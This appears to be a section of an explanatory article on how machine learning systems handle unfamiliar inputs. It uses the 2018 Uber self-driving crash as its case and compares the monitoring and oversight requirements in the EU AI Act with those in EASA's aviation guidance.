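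The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates these tasks in its guidance on machine learning. It wants a system in operation to monitor whether its current inputs are within the conditions it was designed for. Separately, it wants the developer to record data from daily use and assess deviations over time, such as inputs drifting away from the original assumptions, which could impair the system's ability to generalise.

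### A pedestrian without a usable label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its automated driving system was in control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes her as crossing the road outside a crosswalk. She was walking a bicycle, according to the board's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

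*Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that the self-driving Uber SUV's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle and then switched between labels, including "bicycle" and "other". It restarted its tracking each time the label changed, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to brake safely. At about 40 miles per hour, the car was roughly 100 metres away when the radar first detected her and 21 metres away when the system identified the bicycle in its path.

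The system had a "pedestrian" label, but NBC Boston, quoting an NTSB document, reports that the software could apply it only to objects near a crosswalk. At that spot on the road, the classifier therefore had no correct label for the woman, just as it had none for the airplane. The gap came from the designers' assumptions about where people walk, and more photographs of pedestrians would not necessarily have closed it.

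A novelty detector might not have flagged her. A person with a bicycle is a common sight, and her features may have been close to those of familiar pedestrians and cyclists. But the changing labels were themselves a warning. A car can slow down whenever the label for something near its path keeps changing, without having to identify the object.

The system also relied on a person to step in. Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver was watching a video and didn't see the woman in time. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one. Even an attentive driver might not have been able to stop after a warning in the last second or two. Uber later changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate,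 and it reflects both a better classifier and an earlier fallback.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Three of its articles bear directly on unfamiliar inputs:

- Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that use a system instructions describing its accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect its performance.
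- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard its output and stop it. They should also stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

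None of these articles explicitly requires novelty detection. The closest provision, in Article 15, concerns inputs an attacker has designed to make a model fail. A provider could try to comply in other ways, such as by warning in the instructions that the classifier is untested on drawings, or by accepting pictures from only one type of camera.

Article 14 is harder to satisfy without a novelty signal. Someone who can't judge the input themselves can't watch for anomalies if a confident wrong label looks exactly like a confident right one. So one can reasonably argue that some high-risk systems need a novelty detector, though this depends on the system and the article's wording does not settle it.

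These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission originally gave August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting dates for most of the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June 2026 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU sectoral legislation. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the postponement had entered into force.

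### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA's guidance comes closer to demanding novelty detection. It centres on the operational design domain, the conditions in which developers intend a system to work. The guidance says developers should build the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within this domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". A range check would catch an altitude or brightness beyond the specified limits. A distribution check can also catch an unusual combination of values that are each normal on their own.

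Under the guidance, each output should also come with an indication of confidence, which should be monitored to check that it stays at the specified level. Developers should record the monitoring results, with enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around any deviation. Users should be trained in procedures for handling these results, and information about unsafe conditions must reach them early enough for them to act. The guidance therefore covers what a pilot or controller should do after a warning, which novelty benchmarks leave out.

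The guidance does not prescribe a particular score or an acceptable rate of missed inputs, and it describes its objectives as a first set, not as definitive requirements. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by the company Daedalean and EASA, includes out-of-distribution detection in its safety assessment and pairs it with runtime monitoring for a system that detects other air traffic.

Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, responding to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 to 15. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. In June 2026, EASA also released a new version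 of its guidance, which extends to more autonomous systems.

A monitor of this kind can only compare inputs with the domain that engineers have written down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls defining that domain a key remaining challenge and finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into requirements for a neural network. The Uber crash shows why this step can matter. If engineers assume that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks but never state this as a limit of the domain, a monitor has no basis for flagging a person who crosses elsewhere.
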